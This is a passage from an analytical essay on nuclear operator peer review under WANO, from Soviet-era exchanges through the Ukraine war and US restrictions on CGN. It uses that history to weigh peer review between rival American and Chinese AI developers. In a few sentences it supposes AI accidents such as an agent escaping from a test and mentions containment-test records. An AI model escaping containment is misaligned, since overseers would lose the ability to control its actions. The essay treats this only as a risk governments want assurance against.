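Visitors can never be certain that their hosts are showing them normal practice. Brochman may have just been being polite when he told a regional Communist Party newspaper that nobody had hidden anything, but five months later he and Callan told their own managers that the conversations had been "exceptionally frank and candid". Their report contains details that no host would have put on show, including that Unit 1 had sunk into the sand about twice as far as its design allowed. They probably learned more from four weeks beside working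 inspectors than they would have from a tour. Their experience is some evidence that visiting engineers could tell a real AI testing programme from a staged one, although software tests are easier to rearrange for visitors than a reactor.

American inspectors completed a second exchange in 1990, according to the NRC. A schedule from the NRC (1991) lists a five-week visit by three Soviet inspectors that January and February, followed by a trip for 15 American engineers to watch Soviet crews anneal a reactor vessel. Annealing heats the steel to restore toughness lost to radiation, and the Americans were considering it for their own plants.

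### Visits between plants

In May 1989 operators from 31 countries met in Moscow to sign WANO's charter, hoping to prevent accidents and improve the industry's public image, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). That article gives the number of participating organisations as 150, while *Source Book Soviet-Designed Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's policy organisation, gives it as 144.

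WANO began with visits between plants. By 1991, every nuclear plant in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union had sent a team to a Western plant, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. The East European plants sent their managers or chief engineers and received Western staff in return.

In July 1992 six people from the Hatch plant in Georgia spent a week at Smolensk in western Russia, according to *The Hatch-Smolensk exchange*. They included Glenn Goode, the manager of engineering support, and John Lewis, the manager of operations. Smolensk has three RBMKs, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. In 1994 seven people from Ukraine's Khmelnitsky plant spent ten days at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska. *Fort Calhoun Station* (Lukowski, 2017) reports that Victor Sapronov, their plant director, said the Americans had answered every question as fully as they could. Six of his colleagues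 came the following year.

These visits were technical exchanges rather than peer reviews. In 1993, engineers from Russia's Balakovo plant came to San Onofre in California, returning a visit the Americans had made earlier that year. A San Onofre spokesman said the purpose was to exchange technical information, not to evaluate anything, and guessed that the Russians were ten years behind in training techniques. Neither team compared the other's plant with a written standard or left a list of weaknesses to correct.

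A visit could still change what a manager wanted for his own plant. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Group Visits San Onofre Facility* reports that Pavel Ipatov, Balakovo's director, was most impressed by San Onofre's method of finding the "root cause" of a fault and told reporters he would like it at his own site. Four years earlier, Callan and Brochman were troubled that Soviet investigators did the opposite, stopping once they had found the person to blame.

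### The first peer review

Peer review came to the region from the American nuclear industry. In September 1991 Anatoly Kontsevoy, the director of WANO's Moscow centre, watched an INPO team evaluate the Fort Calhoun plant. Lukowski reports that Kontsevoy was studying INPO's process to see whether the Soviet Union could start something similar. WANO held its first review five months later, at the Paks plant in Hungary, using a method based on INPO's.

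WANO has described the Paks team only as international. A public summary includes some of the team's findings. The reviewers praised the control room staff, the training programme, the housekeeping and the managers' willingness to follow the best international practice. They wanted the plant to improve its use of written procedures, its shift handovers and its tagging of out-of-service equipment, and to make more use of lessons from other plants. They also noticed overloaded electrical cable trays. The summary does not cover how serious these weaknesses were or what Paks did about them.

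Paks was an easy place to start because it was already used to foreign advice. In 1988 Hungary had been the first Eastern Bloc country to receive an operational safety mission from the IAEA, according to MVM Paks Nuclear Power Plant's *Several good practices identified by international review at Paks NPP* (2024). By early 1991 the plant had carried out or made good progress on 127 of that mission's 140 recommendations and proposals. Its experience is therefore weak evidence of how review would work at a bad plant or one whose operators were reluctant.

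Peer review began after the Cold War rivalry had ended. By February 1992 Hungary was no longer communist, and the Soviet Union had dissolved two months earlier. During the Cold War, the exchanges between rivals were government inspections and plant visits.

WANO ran more trial reviews in 1992 and 1993 and started a regular voluntary programme in 1994. Published accounts of those years name Westerners who visited Russian and Ukrainian plants, but the Western members of the early review teams there are much harder to identify. The IAEA's missions are better documented. By 1997, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, IAEA teams had made 15 studies of past safety incidents at 13 plants in the former Soviet Union, as well as broader reviews of operations at several of those plants.

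### What changed at the plants, and why

Soviet-designed plants became safer in several respects during these years. The most important changes to the RBMKs had little to do with visits between operators, and WANO does not advise on design. Soviet designers altered the control rods that had contributed to the Chernobyl disaster and added 24 fast-acting rods to shut the reactor down. Some of this work was under way before WANO had done much. When Callan and Brochman toured Chernobyl in August 1989, its managers told them that the plant had already changed its fuel to make the reactors more stable and would fit a faster shutdown system to Unit 3 that autumn.

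The oldest Soviet pressurised-water reactors also improved. *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*, an account from the mid-1990s, reports that plants had annealed most of the reactor vessels and cut leakage from the structures around the reactors by a factor of ten. The IAEA had identified and ranked the weaknesses of these reactors. But engineers were still looking for a way to stop insulation from clogging the sumps of a later model, the same kind of fault that GAEN's tests had exposed at Zaporozhie years before.

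Contact between operators probably had more influence on how people worked. The same account describes new operating procedures, better radiation protection and cleaner plants. It reports that plants were addressing their poor procedures and maintenance through exchanges with the West, including twinning, a standing partnership between two plants. Zaporozhie had partners in France, Germany and the United States. This is evidence for help between peers in general, of which peer review was only one form.

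Western governments were also trying to change the same operating habits. William Young, who ran the American aid programme for plant managers in the former Soviet Union, thought it impractical to close the dangerous reactors. He therefore concentrated on operating practices, which he called "the most effective, practical, short-term way" to make the reactors safer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). PNNL (2001), a report from an American national laboratory, describes a training centre that the United States and Russia established at Balakovo, where instructors began extensive courses in 1993. Balakovo's managers visited San Onofre that same year, so it would be hard to tell how much any later improvement in the operators' training owed to the visit and how much to the courses.

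The aid was also much larger in scale. By 1997 donor countries had funded or proposed more than 1,000 nuclear safety projects worth about $1.6 billion, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. *Safety of Soviet-Designed Nuclear Reactors* (1994), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 58 such reactors in operation, so that total comes to roughly $27 million per reactor. Some grants required the recipient to work towards closing its oldest reactors, whereas a review team could only recommend changes.

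Even at Paks, which has an unusually full public record, it is impossible to isolate the effect of peer review. An IAEA team that came nine months after WANO's found that staff sometimes acted against written instructions or without any, which supports the WANO reviewers' concern about procedures. A follow-up team in 1995 found considerably fewer safety-significant events, but it covered two and a half years of operation, compared with more than five for the earlier team. The share of events detected by the plant's own routine testing is a better measure. It had risen from 5% in 1987–89 to 14% in 1990–92, and the 1995 team found further improvement in the testing programme. Most of the measured rise therefore came before the WANO review could have had much effect. Paks was also spending heavily on equipment, including $9.2 million on safety upgrades in 1995.

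Elsewhere, lack of money limited what advice could do. In 1993 Zaporozhie was paid for only 40% of the electricity it supplied and lost 427 highly qualified workers, according to *Zaporozhye (Zaporizhzhya) Nuclear Power Plant*, a profile from December 1995. Its manager reportedly said that all safety upgrade programmes had stopped because the plant owed money to Russian institutes. An IAEA team in 1994 found some elements of a good safety culture but thought the staff needed to be more self-critical. Another team found that, despite five years of foreign visits, serious events had become more frequent over the previous two years because control rods were sticking.

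Russian plants had similar troubles. For lack of money, they carried out scheduled maintenance on only 19 of 25 units in 1996, and workers at six plants waited three to four months for their wages, according to *Nuclear Energy in the Russian Federation*, a chapter of the Nuclear Energy Institute's source book. That November, a spokesman for the Russian regulator said that a lack of money had paralysed its work too.

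Because of WANO's confidentiality rule, outsiders cannot read what the early reviewers found at a Russian or Ukrainian plant, check which weaknesses the plant corrected, or learn whether the reviewers missed something that later caused an accident. Much of what is public comes from the nuclear industry, which wanted to show that its efforts were working. Even if WANO published every report, the reports would only partly show whether the reviews made plants safer, because the same plants also received visits, IAEA missions and foreign money within a few years, and there was no group of similar plants without this help to compare them with.

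Visits and reviews showed managers better ways of working and probably helped some plants adopt them. The changes to the reactors came mainly from designers, regulators and aid. Advocates of similar exchanges in AI can cite the 1990s as evidence that engineers from hostile systems can discuss each other's failings honestly, but not that peer review alone made dangerous plants safe.

### The conditions that helped

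The exchanges followed the recent disaster at Chernobyl. In 1989 Callan and Brochman walked through Pripyat, where the plant's workers had lived, and found it abandoned except for a few people employed at sites such as a research station. AI developers have had alarming incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but none has forced a town to evacuate, so developers probably have a weaker sense of common danger.

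Politics mattered at least as much. The invasion of Afghanistan stopped the earlier exchanges, and they restarted only after the two leaders met. This supports McGuire's argument that governments' incentives must change first. But trust between the two bureaucracies was still low when the visits began in 1987, as the officer on the chair shows. The leaders' decision to talk was enough to get engineers into each other's plants, and the engineers became frank with each other once they were there.

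Nuclear operators also had little to lose commercially. The Omaha utility that ran Fort Calhoun did not compete with Khmelnitsky for customers, so it could explain how it trained its operators without losing sales. Companies that build reactors compete abroad, but WANO brought together the companies that run them. Frontier AI developers both build and run their models, and the American and Chinese developers sell rival models worldwide, so their engineers would have more reason to guard what they know.

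Visits were also cheaper than aid and raised fewer legal problems. Western companies hesitated to install safety equipment in Soviet-designed reactors because they feared liability if an accident followed, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. Visiting engineers installed no equipment, which may be why the plants could complete their first round of visits by 1991, while coordination and liability problems were still delaying some of the aid.

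Finally, the two states agreed on their memorandum first, 13 months before WANO's founding and nearly four years before the review at Paks. Soviet plants belonged to the state, so their directors could hardly have invited Americans without official approval, and the memorandum showed that both governments accepted such contact. It also named the subjects for technical exchange and assigned a group of specialists to each. Public accounts of the US–Chinese talks on AI up to 21 November 2026 describe no comparable arrangement. An American or Chinese developer that invited its rival's engineers would therefore have less political protection than the nuclear operators had in 1989.

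## Whether peer review outlasts war and export controls

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 interrupted exchanges between government officials. WANO's members are operators, so their exchanges might be harder to interrupt. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the severest test of this, because operators in both countries belonged to WANO's Moscow centre. American restrictions on China General Nuclear (CGN), a Chinese state-owned operator, were a milder test, but they are more relevant to AI developers because the United States and China are rivals and not at war.

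### Ukrainian engineers in Russia before 2022

Ukrainian plants had belonged to WANO's Moscow centre since WANO began in 1989, and their engineers visited Russian plants. In December 2012 specialists from Zaporizhzhia spent three days at the Kursk plant in western Russia comparing how stations check new equipment and parts on arrival, according to EuropaWire's *WANO MC technical support mission was held at Kursk NPP* (2012). Ukrainians also sat on the 27-member team that reviewed Kursk.

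Such visits continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. Balakovo, the Russian plant whose managers had visited San Onofre in 1993, had its fifth WANO review some time after 2015. The 26 reviewers came from nine countries, including Ukraine, Russia, the United States, Britain and Iran, according to NS Energy's *Balakovo NPP in Russia completes international safety check*. Ukrainians also helped recheck the Kola plant after its 2017 review. The fighting had not yet reached a nuclear plant when these reviews took place.

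Energoatom, the state company that runs Ukraine's power reactors, had meanwhile begun to move its reviews from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre. In February 2017 the two centres reviewed Energoatom's Rovno plant together, the first time two WANO centres had shared a review. In October 2019 Energoatom agreed that the Paris centre would carry out all its reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. The chairman of the Moscow centre also signed the agreement. The announcement gave no reason for the change. The Moscow centre would probably have lost its part in Ukrainian reviews even without the invasion, but by agreement.

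### Energoatom and Chernobyl leave the Moscow centre

Russian troops seized Chernobyl on 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion, and controlled Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, by 4 March. Petro Kotin, the head of Ukraine's Energoatom, then appealed to the heads of WANO's Paris, Atlanta and Tokyo centres. He wanted Energoatom to work through the Paris centre or join the Atlanta one. He also wanted a new regional centre for operators of VVERs, the Soviet-designed pressurised-water reactors that Ukraine uses, and asked WANO to consider closing its Moscow centre.

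Kotin's other requests went well beyond WANO's usual business. Ukrinform's *Energoatom asks world nuclear community to stop Russia’s nuclear terrorism* reports that he wanted official appeals to the United Nations, NATO and governments for a no-fly zone against Russian aircraft and a ban on Russian troops within 30 kilometres of nuclear sites. He also asked for urgent missions to Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia that excluded the Moscow centre.

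WANO's Governing Board granted the transfer on 31 March, five weeks after the invasion. Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) lists 15 reactors that moved: six at Zaporizhzhia, four at Rovno, three at the South Ukraine plant and two at Khmelnitsky. The Moscow centre has three seats on the board, and their holders' votes are not public. WANO let the Ukrainians leave the Moscow centre but kept the centre open and the Russians in the association. It did not set up a separate centre for VVERs.

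The Chernobyl plant, which no longer produces power but is still a WANO member, applied separately and received approval on 6 July. Its managers said the invasion and the seizure of their plant had made it impossible to stay with the Moscow centre. The "last argument", according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022), was that the centre had issued no statement condemning Russia's conduct.

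The centre was badly placed to issue one. Its director since 2015, Vasily Aksenov, had spent most of the previous two decades at Rosenergoatom and other Russian nuclear companies, according to WANO, and the head of Rosenergoatom is among its governors. Its staff and governors also have to deal with the Russian government. An AI association with an office in Beijing or San Francisco would have the same weakness if the host government did something members elsewhere thought indefensible.

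### Zaporizhzhia goes without a review

In October 2022 WANO's members met in Prague, where the board passed a resolution on Zaporizhzhia. The board called for "every effort" to let the operators work without interference, and promised that no member plant would become isolated from the industry. Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, said that in normal conditions the association would have scheduled a peer review at once. It could not do so until it was sure its people would be safe, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*. The London office was looking into other help it might be able to give.

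Besides the danger, the competing Russian and Ukrainian claims to the plant were probably an obstacle, because a review starts with an invitation from the operator. Energoatom's Ukrainian staff were still running the plant under Russian occupation, but earlier that month President Vladimir Putin had decreed that Russia would take it over. Ukraine called the decree "null and void". WANO would have had to decide whose invitation counted and which centre should choose the team.

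The IAEA did get into the Zaporizhzhia plant. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, visited in September 2022 and was negotiating with the presidents of both countries over a safety zone around it. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the IAEA, whereas WANO is an association of power companies and has no comparable standing with a government or an army. Engkvist said WANO would continue to support the IAEA's safety efforts.

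At the next general meeting, in Abu Dhabi, the board promised "focused support" to Kursk as well as Zaporizhzhia, since both were now close to military operations. Engineers from the two plants had shared information about spare parts a decade earlier. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'* describes a resolution that again opposed isolating any plant and asked all members to review WANO's advice on staying safe during armed conflict. Neither announcement mentions a completed WANO visit to Zaporizhzhia.

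When Tom Mitchell stepped down as WANO's chairman, he told World Nuclear News that the industry had "remained united" during his six years. That is true of membership, since Energoatom and Rosenergoatom both still belong, but less so of peer review. In October 2022, WANO's chief executive thought Zaporizhzhia needed a review but could not provide one.

### Other departures from Moscow

The Moscow centre has also lost plants elsewhere in Eastern Europe, though it is unclear when. In July 2022, Chernobyl's managers named Hungary and the Czech Republic among the countries in the Moscow centre's area. By May 2026, the Paris members listed in WANO's *Paris Centre* included the Czech operator ČEZ, the Slovak operator Slovenské elektrárne, and the Hungarian company that runs Paks, where WANO held its first review.

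WANO does not give dates or reasons for these moves. Some of the companies may have changed centres before the war, or had ties to both. Nanias writes in *WANO pre jadrových vedcov?*, a Slovak blog post from November 2026, that Slovakia left the Moscow centre in protest at the war, but he cites no document. Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant is not on the Paris list, so it has probably stayed with Moscow. The war may have split the old Soviet-bloc membership, but only the Ukrainian moves have a public date and explanation.

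### Who visits Russian plants now

No published account that gives reviewers' nationalities shows a Western WANO reviewer visiting Russia since the invasion. Some may have gone, because Russian announcements often omit nationalities. In July 2026, for example, Atom Media's *The World’s Only Floating Nuclear Power Plant* reported that 13 "international experts" had spent two weeks on the Akademik Lomonosov, a floating power station at Pevek in the Russian Arctic, but did not say where they came from. An Arabic version of the announcement, الموجز's *المحطة النووية العائمة الوحيدة بالعالم تنجح بالمراجعة الدورية*, adds that a Chinese representative took part at the station's separate unit in St Petersburg.

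The foreigners whose countries are named in such accounts mostly come from states on good terms with Russia. The Moscow centre held a three-day meeting on maintenance documents at Novovoronezh in April 2026, with foreign guests from India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus, according to Mail.ru's *На площадке Нововоронежской АЭС атомщики обменялись лучшими производственными практиками*. Such groups no longer seem to have the mix of the earlier Kursk team, in which Iranians, Belarusians and Armenians worked beside Ukrainians, Hungarians, Czechs and Romanians.

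China has taken a larger part in peer review. WANO's Shanghai office was due to review Russia's Kalinin plant in November and December 2026. Wang Tingkui, a Chinese engineer who works for the Moscow centre, went there beforehand to examine the simulators on which his team would watch the operators. He told his hosts that an outsider can notice problems that people inside an organisation miss, according to the Russian newspaper Комсомольская правда (*Эксперт ВАО АЭС из Китая высоко оценил техническую базу учебно-тренировочного подразделения*). By late November, no report had appeared that the review had taken place. A Chinese team can still find faults at a Russian plant, though it can do little to reassure Russia's adversaries.

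Western engineers have entered a Russian plant through the IAEA, which sent 12 experts to Novovoronezh in January 2025. Atom Media's *An OSART Mission Begins at Novovoronezh NPP to Assess Operational Safety* lists Britain, France, China, Iran and Brazil among their countries. The mission ran from 13 to 30 January at the Russian government's request, according to the IAEA (2025). On the public evidence, the IAEA kept sending Western specialists into Russian plants during the war, while the operators' association may not have. This counts against the expectation that private exchange survives when official relations fail.

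### Americans and Russians at Akkuyu

Americans and Russians have still worked on the same WANO team outside Russia. In autumn 2026 the Moscow centre reviewed the first reactor at Akkuyu, on Turkey's southern coast, before its planned start-up in December. Rosatom is building the plant and will own it. The review began in September with a separate stage in which Wang Tingkui's team watched control-room operators handle three simulator scenarios, including equipment failures, according to *Эксперты начали предпусковую проверку первого блока АЭС "Аккую"* (2026), a report by the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ.

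The main stage lasted two weeks. ПРАЙМ's *Эксперты определили пять сильных сторон АЭС "Аккую"* (2026) lists 17 experts on the team, from Belarus, Bulgaria, China, Russia, Slovakia and the United States. They came from WANO's offices in Moscow, Paris, Atlanta and Shanghai, and from plants including Kursk, Kozloduy and Slovakia's Bohunice, according to *Akkuyu'da devreye alma öncesi kritik inceleme tamamlandı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit. The newspaper report names no American plant, so any American reviewer probably worked for the Atlanta centre itself. Someone from Bohunice took part even though Slovakia's operator had moved to the Paris centre, so leaving the Moscow centre evidently does not stop a company's staff from joining a team that Moscow leads.

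This is the best evidence that peer review can still take place between rival states, though it is weaker evidence that the reviewers are candid. The plant's press office announced five strengths, including an up-to-date simulator and good protection against wildfires, and a score of 95% for openness. It announced no weaknesses, which is normal because WANO reviews are confidential, but outsiders cannot tell whether the American and Russian reviewers spoke frankly to each other or found anything serious.

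Holding the visit in Turkey made it easier, because Turkey deals with both Russia and the West, and a review there does not require an American to enter Russia or a Russian to enter the United States. Western governments' caution about sanctioning Rosatom also helped. According to *An uncertain future for Rosatom’s nuclear technology exports* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, the corporation has not faced significant Western sanctions, unlike many Russian energy companies. Contact between operators may have lasted partly because governments chose not to forbid it.

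### American restrictions on CGN

CGN did face direct American restrictions. In 2016 the US government charged the company, along with a naturalised American citizen born in Taiwan and his firm, with conspiring to help produce special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) in China without permission. According to the indictment, the aim was to help CGN design and make reactor components more quickly and cheaply. The man pleaded guilty in January 2017.

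In October 2018 the Energy Department announced that officials would by default deny requests to send nuclear technology to CGN or its subsidiaries, and applications for licences to export nuclear material and equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018) explains that officials feared China would use American civil technology in submarines and in floating reactors for the South China Sea. The policy was more favourable to transfers for operational safety at other Chinese companies. In August 2019 the Commerce Department went further and put CGN on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive items under US export jurisdiction only with a licence.

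CGN stayed in WANO through all of this. On 21 February 2019, four months after the Energy Department's announcement and six months before the Entity List entry, WANO's members met in South Africa and voted to open an office in Shanghai. CGN was one of the four Chinese members that welcomed the decision. World Nuclear News' *WANO to open branch office in China* quotes WANO's chairman, Jacques Régaldo, as saying that it had the "overwhelming support" of members worldwide. The announcement gave no vote count, so it is unclear whether American operators supported the office.

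The vote was compatible with the American controls, which restrict transfers of technology and goods, because an office in Shanghai need not involve either. WANO's reviewers also do not advise on designing and making reactor parts, which was the subject of the government's complaint against CGN. The CGN case is therefore good evidence that a company under American restrictions can remain in a shared safety association, but much weaker evidence that American engineers could keep visiting its plants.

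### The Shanghai office since 2019

The plan for a Shanghai centre was older than the dispute over CGN. China Daily's *CNNC and WANO initiate fifth center in Shanghai* (2017) dates it to 2013, when WANO and China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) looked for a way to keep up with China's reactor building. Central ministries and the Shanghai government supported the plan. WANO decided to start with a branch of about 40 people, develop it into a support centre able to help the regional centres, and finally make it a full regional centre.

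WANO completed the registration of the branch in April 2020. The branch's director was Joel Bohlmann, and its three deputies came from Chinese operators, according to *Safety Organisation Completes Registration Of China Branch Office* (Dalton, 2020). One deputy, Zou Yongping, was from CGN, which had been on the Entity List for eight months. The pandemic delayed moving staff to Shanghai and training them at other centres.

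Progress has been slow since then. In 2025 NucNet, a nuclear news service, reported that WANO was planning to make Shanghai its fifth regional centre, and Mitchell said work was continuing. In May 2026 the office was still in the second stage. It had 68 staff under its director, Chen Hua, according to WANO's *Shanghai Office*, compared with 157 at the Paris centre in December 2025. WANO has not explained the delay. The pandemic is one likely cause, and politics may be another, but no published account establishes that.

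The Shanghai office gives China a larger role in WANO, but it could also reduce contact between Chinese operators and foreigners. Chinese plants have so far belonged to centres elsewhere. CGN and its stations, including Daya Bay and Taishan, are members of the Paris centre, and other Chinese operators have governors at the Moscow and Tokyo centres. These ties bring Chinese engineers into regular contact with French, Russian and Japanese colleagues. If all the Chinese operators moved their membership to Shanghai, fewer foreigners might take part in their reviews, though WANO says the office will be international and independent.

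None of those centres is American. An American could still join a review in China, since teams borrow people from other regions, but there is no public record of whether any has done so since 2019. China closed its borders to most travellers during the pandemic, only months after the Entity List entry, so even a complete list of reviewers would not by itself show whether export controls or the border closure had kept Americans away.

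### The remote review of Tianwan 6

WANO found a way to continue its reviews while China's borders were closed. Tianwan 6, a Chinese-designed reactor on the coast north of Shanghai, was due for its pre-start-up review at the beginning of 2021. Its operator, JNPC, discussed the problem with WANO's Moscow centre in November and December 2020, and the two reached an agreement with the China Nuclear Energy Industry Association, the industry's trade body.

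Two teams carried out the review. From 9 to 20 January, Chinese specialists from CNNC, CGN and the State Power Investment Corporation worked at the plant while WANO's international experts guided them online. The station and both teams shared information throughout, according to World Nuclear News' *Pre-startup peer review conducted remotely at Chinese reactor*. A deputy director of the Moscow centre praised both teams at the closing meeting. CGN's specialists took part 17 months after their company was added to the Entity List, although nothing in the published account suggests that Americans were involved.

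The method kept the review on schedule, but the foreign reviewers lost much of what makes a visit valuable. They could ask for documents and question managers by video, but they had to rely on Chinese colleagues to wander into a workshop or notice something that nobody had thought to show them. The weeks that Callan and Brochman spent beside the inspectors at Zaporizhzhia would be hard to reproduce by video.

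WANO's leaders saw remote work as a supplement to visits. Engkvist said that when foreigners could not travel, the Shanghai staff had been able to visit Chinese plants with support from the regional centres. According to Peachey, in *Nuclear power plant safety*, he still considered "having feet on the ground and eyes inside the plant" essential to a review. AI developers might find remote reviews more tempting because their engineers already do most of their work on computers. But American and Chinese developers would each rely on colleagues from the other country to choose what they saw. If they already suspect each other of staging safety work, a remote review would do little to change their minds.

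### What survived, and what AI developers would lack

Russia, Ukraine and China all still belong to WANO, and CGN kept its place despite the American restrictions. Reviews within groups of friendly countries have also continued, and Chinese engineers are increasingly prominent in those that Moscow runs. But visits between Russia and Ukraine stopped. No published account since February 2022 shows a Ukrainian reviewer at a plant in Russia, or a Russian one at a plant under Ukrainian control.

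The association survived both an indictment and a trade blacklist, which offers some encouragement to advocates of exchange between AI developers. But they have no example of American engineers continuing to review a Chinese company after Washington restricted it. The comparison therefore doesn't refute McGuire's doubts about cooperation without a change in governments' incentives, though what happened between 2014 and 2022 is evidence against the strongest version of those doubts.

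WANO also had advantages that an American-Chinese arrangement would lack. Energoatom could leave WANO's Moscow centre and stay in the association because the Paris centre was willing to take it, and an American could join Russians at Akkuyu because Turkey was the host. The leading AI developers are nearly all in the two rival countries. If an American company and a Chinese one stopped visiting each other, they might have no third group of developers with comparable models through which to keep working together.

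## Whether contact between laboratories reassures rival governments

WANO has kept Russians, Ukrainians and Chinese in one association, but that does not show that any government felt safer as a result. A government may want reassurance about three things. It may worry about a rival's intentions, such as whether the rival would attack with a powerful model or keep racing whatever the danger. It may accept that the rival means well but still fear an accident, such as an agent escaping from a test. Or it may want to know what the rival has built, since a secret lead would matter even if the rival were careful.

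Nuclear operators' peer review deals mainly with accidents. Reviewers who watch people at work can judge whether they follow procedures and learn from mistakes. They might also learn a little about intentions, because a developer that voluntarily spends money on safety probably cares about it. But the developer's intentions may differ from its government's, and a careful company can still supply an aggressive army. A host would also want visitors to learn as little as possible about what it has built.

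### Costly signals

Promises do little to reassure a rival, because a reckless government would make them too. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can reassure each other with costly signals, acts that a reckless or hostile state would be less willing to perform than a cautious one. His main result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will. He uses the theory to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

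How much a government is reassured depends on what its rival does. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks its rival is 50% likely to be cautious and 50% likely to be reckless. It then watches whether the rival does something, such as opening a laboratory to visitors.

Illustration: how one act changes a 50% belief that a rival is cautious

| Act | Cautious parties that would do it | Reckless parties that would do it | Belief if the rival does it | Belief if the rival refuses |
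|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Demanding | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Out of 100 cautious and 100 reckless parties, 90 of the cautious and 70 of the reckless would perform the easy act, so 90 of the 160 that perform it, or 56%, are cautious. Of the 100 that would perform the demanding act, 80 are cautious. A more suspicious observer ends up less reassured. If the observer initially sees a 20% chance that a party is cautious, the easy act raises that estimate only to 24%, and the demanding one to 50%.

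Hosting a review on WANO's terms looks more like the easy act, because a reckless developer could invite the reviewers, hear their criticisms in private and change nothing. It might even welcome them for what it could learn, which is McGuire's worry about safety talks in general. Making reviews a condition of membership, as WANO does, weakens the signal further because every member then hosts them. A refusal would be more noticeable, and in the illustration it lowers the observer's belief by 25 points, while performing the easy act raises it by six.

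A developer could make hosting more demanding by letting the reviewers choose on the day which team to watch, or by agreeing to delay a release until it had corrected any serious fault they found. Even a cautious developer would lose money from a delay, but it would have wanted to correct the fault anyway.

*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts. Governments have a harder task than the players in these experiments, because they have to guess how much a rival risks or gives up by an act. An American official may think the host risks nothing by allowing a visit to a Chinese laboratory, while the host thinks it has taken a great risk.

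### Showing enough without showing too much

Openness can also endanger the party being open. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) think monitoring is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that they threaten its security, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. The Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar with Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, adds that the information used for monitoring can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

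Peer review does not require either side to limit anything, but it has the same difficulty. An engineer checking whether a developer properly tests if its models can help with cyberattacks would ask to see some results, and these would show how good the models are at it. The records of a containment test would show what the agent tried and how far it got. By contrast, someone who watches a crew on a reactor simulator learns little that an army could use.

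Whether a review reassures the visiting government depends on what that government is worried about. If it is worried about accidents, developers can explain a good deal about how they prevent them without revealing how capable their best model is. But a government that mainly fears a secret lead wants to know how capable that model is, which is the information the host has most reason to withhold. A review that the host considers safe will therefore not satisfy it.

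### Who would read the report

WANO's reports are confidential, so a review can reassure a foreign government only if someone passes on information about it. Most ways of doing this would make the review less candid.

A certificate like the one Novovoronezh received in 2021 would be the least risky form of disclosure. It reveals no findings, so staff have nothing to fear, but the rival learns only that a visit took place. The host could also announce how many areas for improvement the team had found and how many it had corrected by the follow-up visit. Those figures would be some evidence of whether the developer acts on criticism, but they would also give managers a reason to press the team for fewer findings, or for ones that are easy to correct.

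A developer could give the whole report to its own government, which would decide how much to tell the rival government. Staff would have to assume that officials with power over their company might read what they had said. The rival would have only a summary written by a government it distrusts, which would not be much more reassuring than a promise.

The visiting engineers could instead report to their own government. This would probably persuade officials most, because an American official would sooner believe an American engineer than a Chinese ministry. It would also make the host least candid, since it would have to treat every reviewer as a possible intelligence source. The two sides could reduce this problem by letting reviewers answer only one agreed question, such as whether they had found a serious danger that the host refused to correct. Even then, reviewers might avoid reporting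 such a danger for fear of causing a diplomatic quarrel.

Another way is to pass on only problems that recur across several developers, as WANO's regional centres do with plants, and to name nobody. This protects nuclear operators fairly well because there are hundreds of reactors, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess whose problem it was.

The remaining possibility is to keep the peer review confidential and let governments arrange a separate visit, as states do when they invite an IAEA mission. Staff could then speak frankly to the peer reviewers even if they were guarded with the officials. This protects the review best, but the government visit would be what reassured the rival government. The peer review would help only indirectly, by making the developer safer before the officials arrived.

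### American and Russian weapons laboratories

The closest precedents for visits between AI developers may be visits between nuclear weapons laboratories, whose staff also had secrets to protect. In February 1992, less than two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites. The Russian directors, Vladimir Belugin and Vladimir Nechai, went to Livermore in California and Los Alamos in New Mexico. John Nuckolls of Livermore and Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos went to Sarov and Snezhinsk, two cities that had been secret until recently. Washington and Moscow approved the visits, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Nuclear cooperation essential*.

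Scientists at Los Alamos and Sarov began with joint projects in basic science. The trust they built helped them move on to a more sensitive subject, the protection of nuclear material across the Russian weapons complex. Hecker later edited *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume account by dozens of the Russians and Americans involved. The Arms Control Association's review of the book, *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, describes two decades of work on Russian nuclear safety and security, the risk of proliferation, and nuclear science. Physics Today's review, also titled *Doomed to Cooperate*, credits the scientists with improving security and accounting for nuclear materials.

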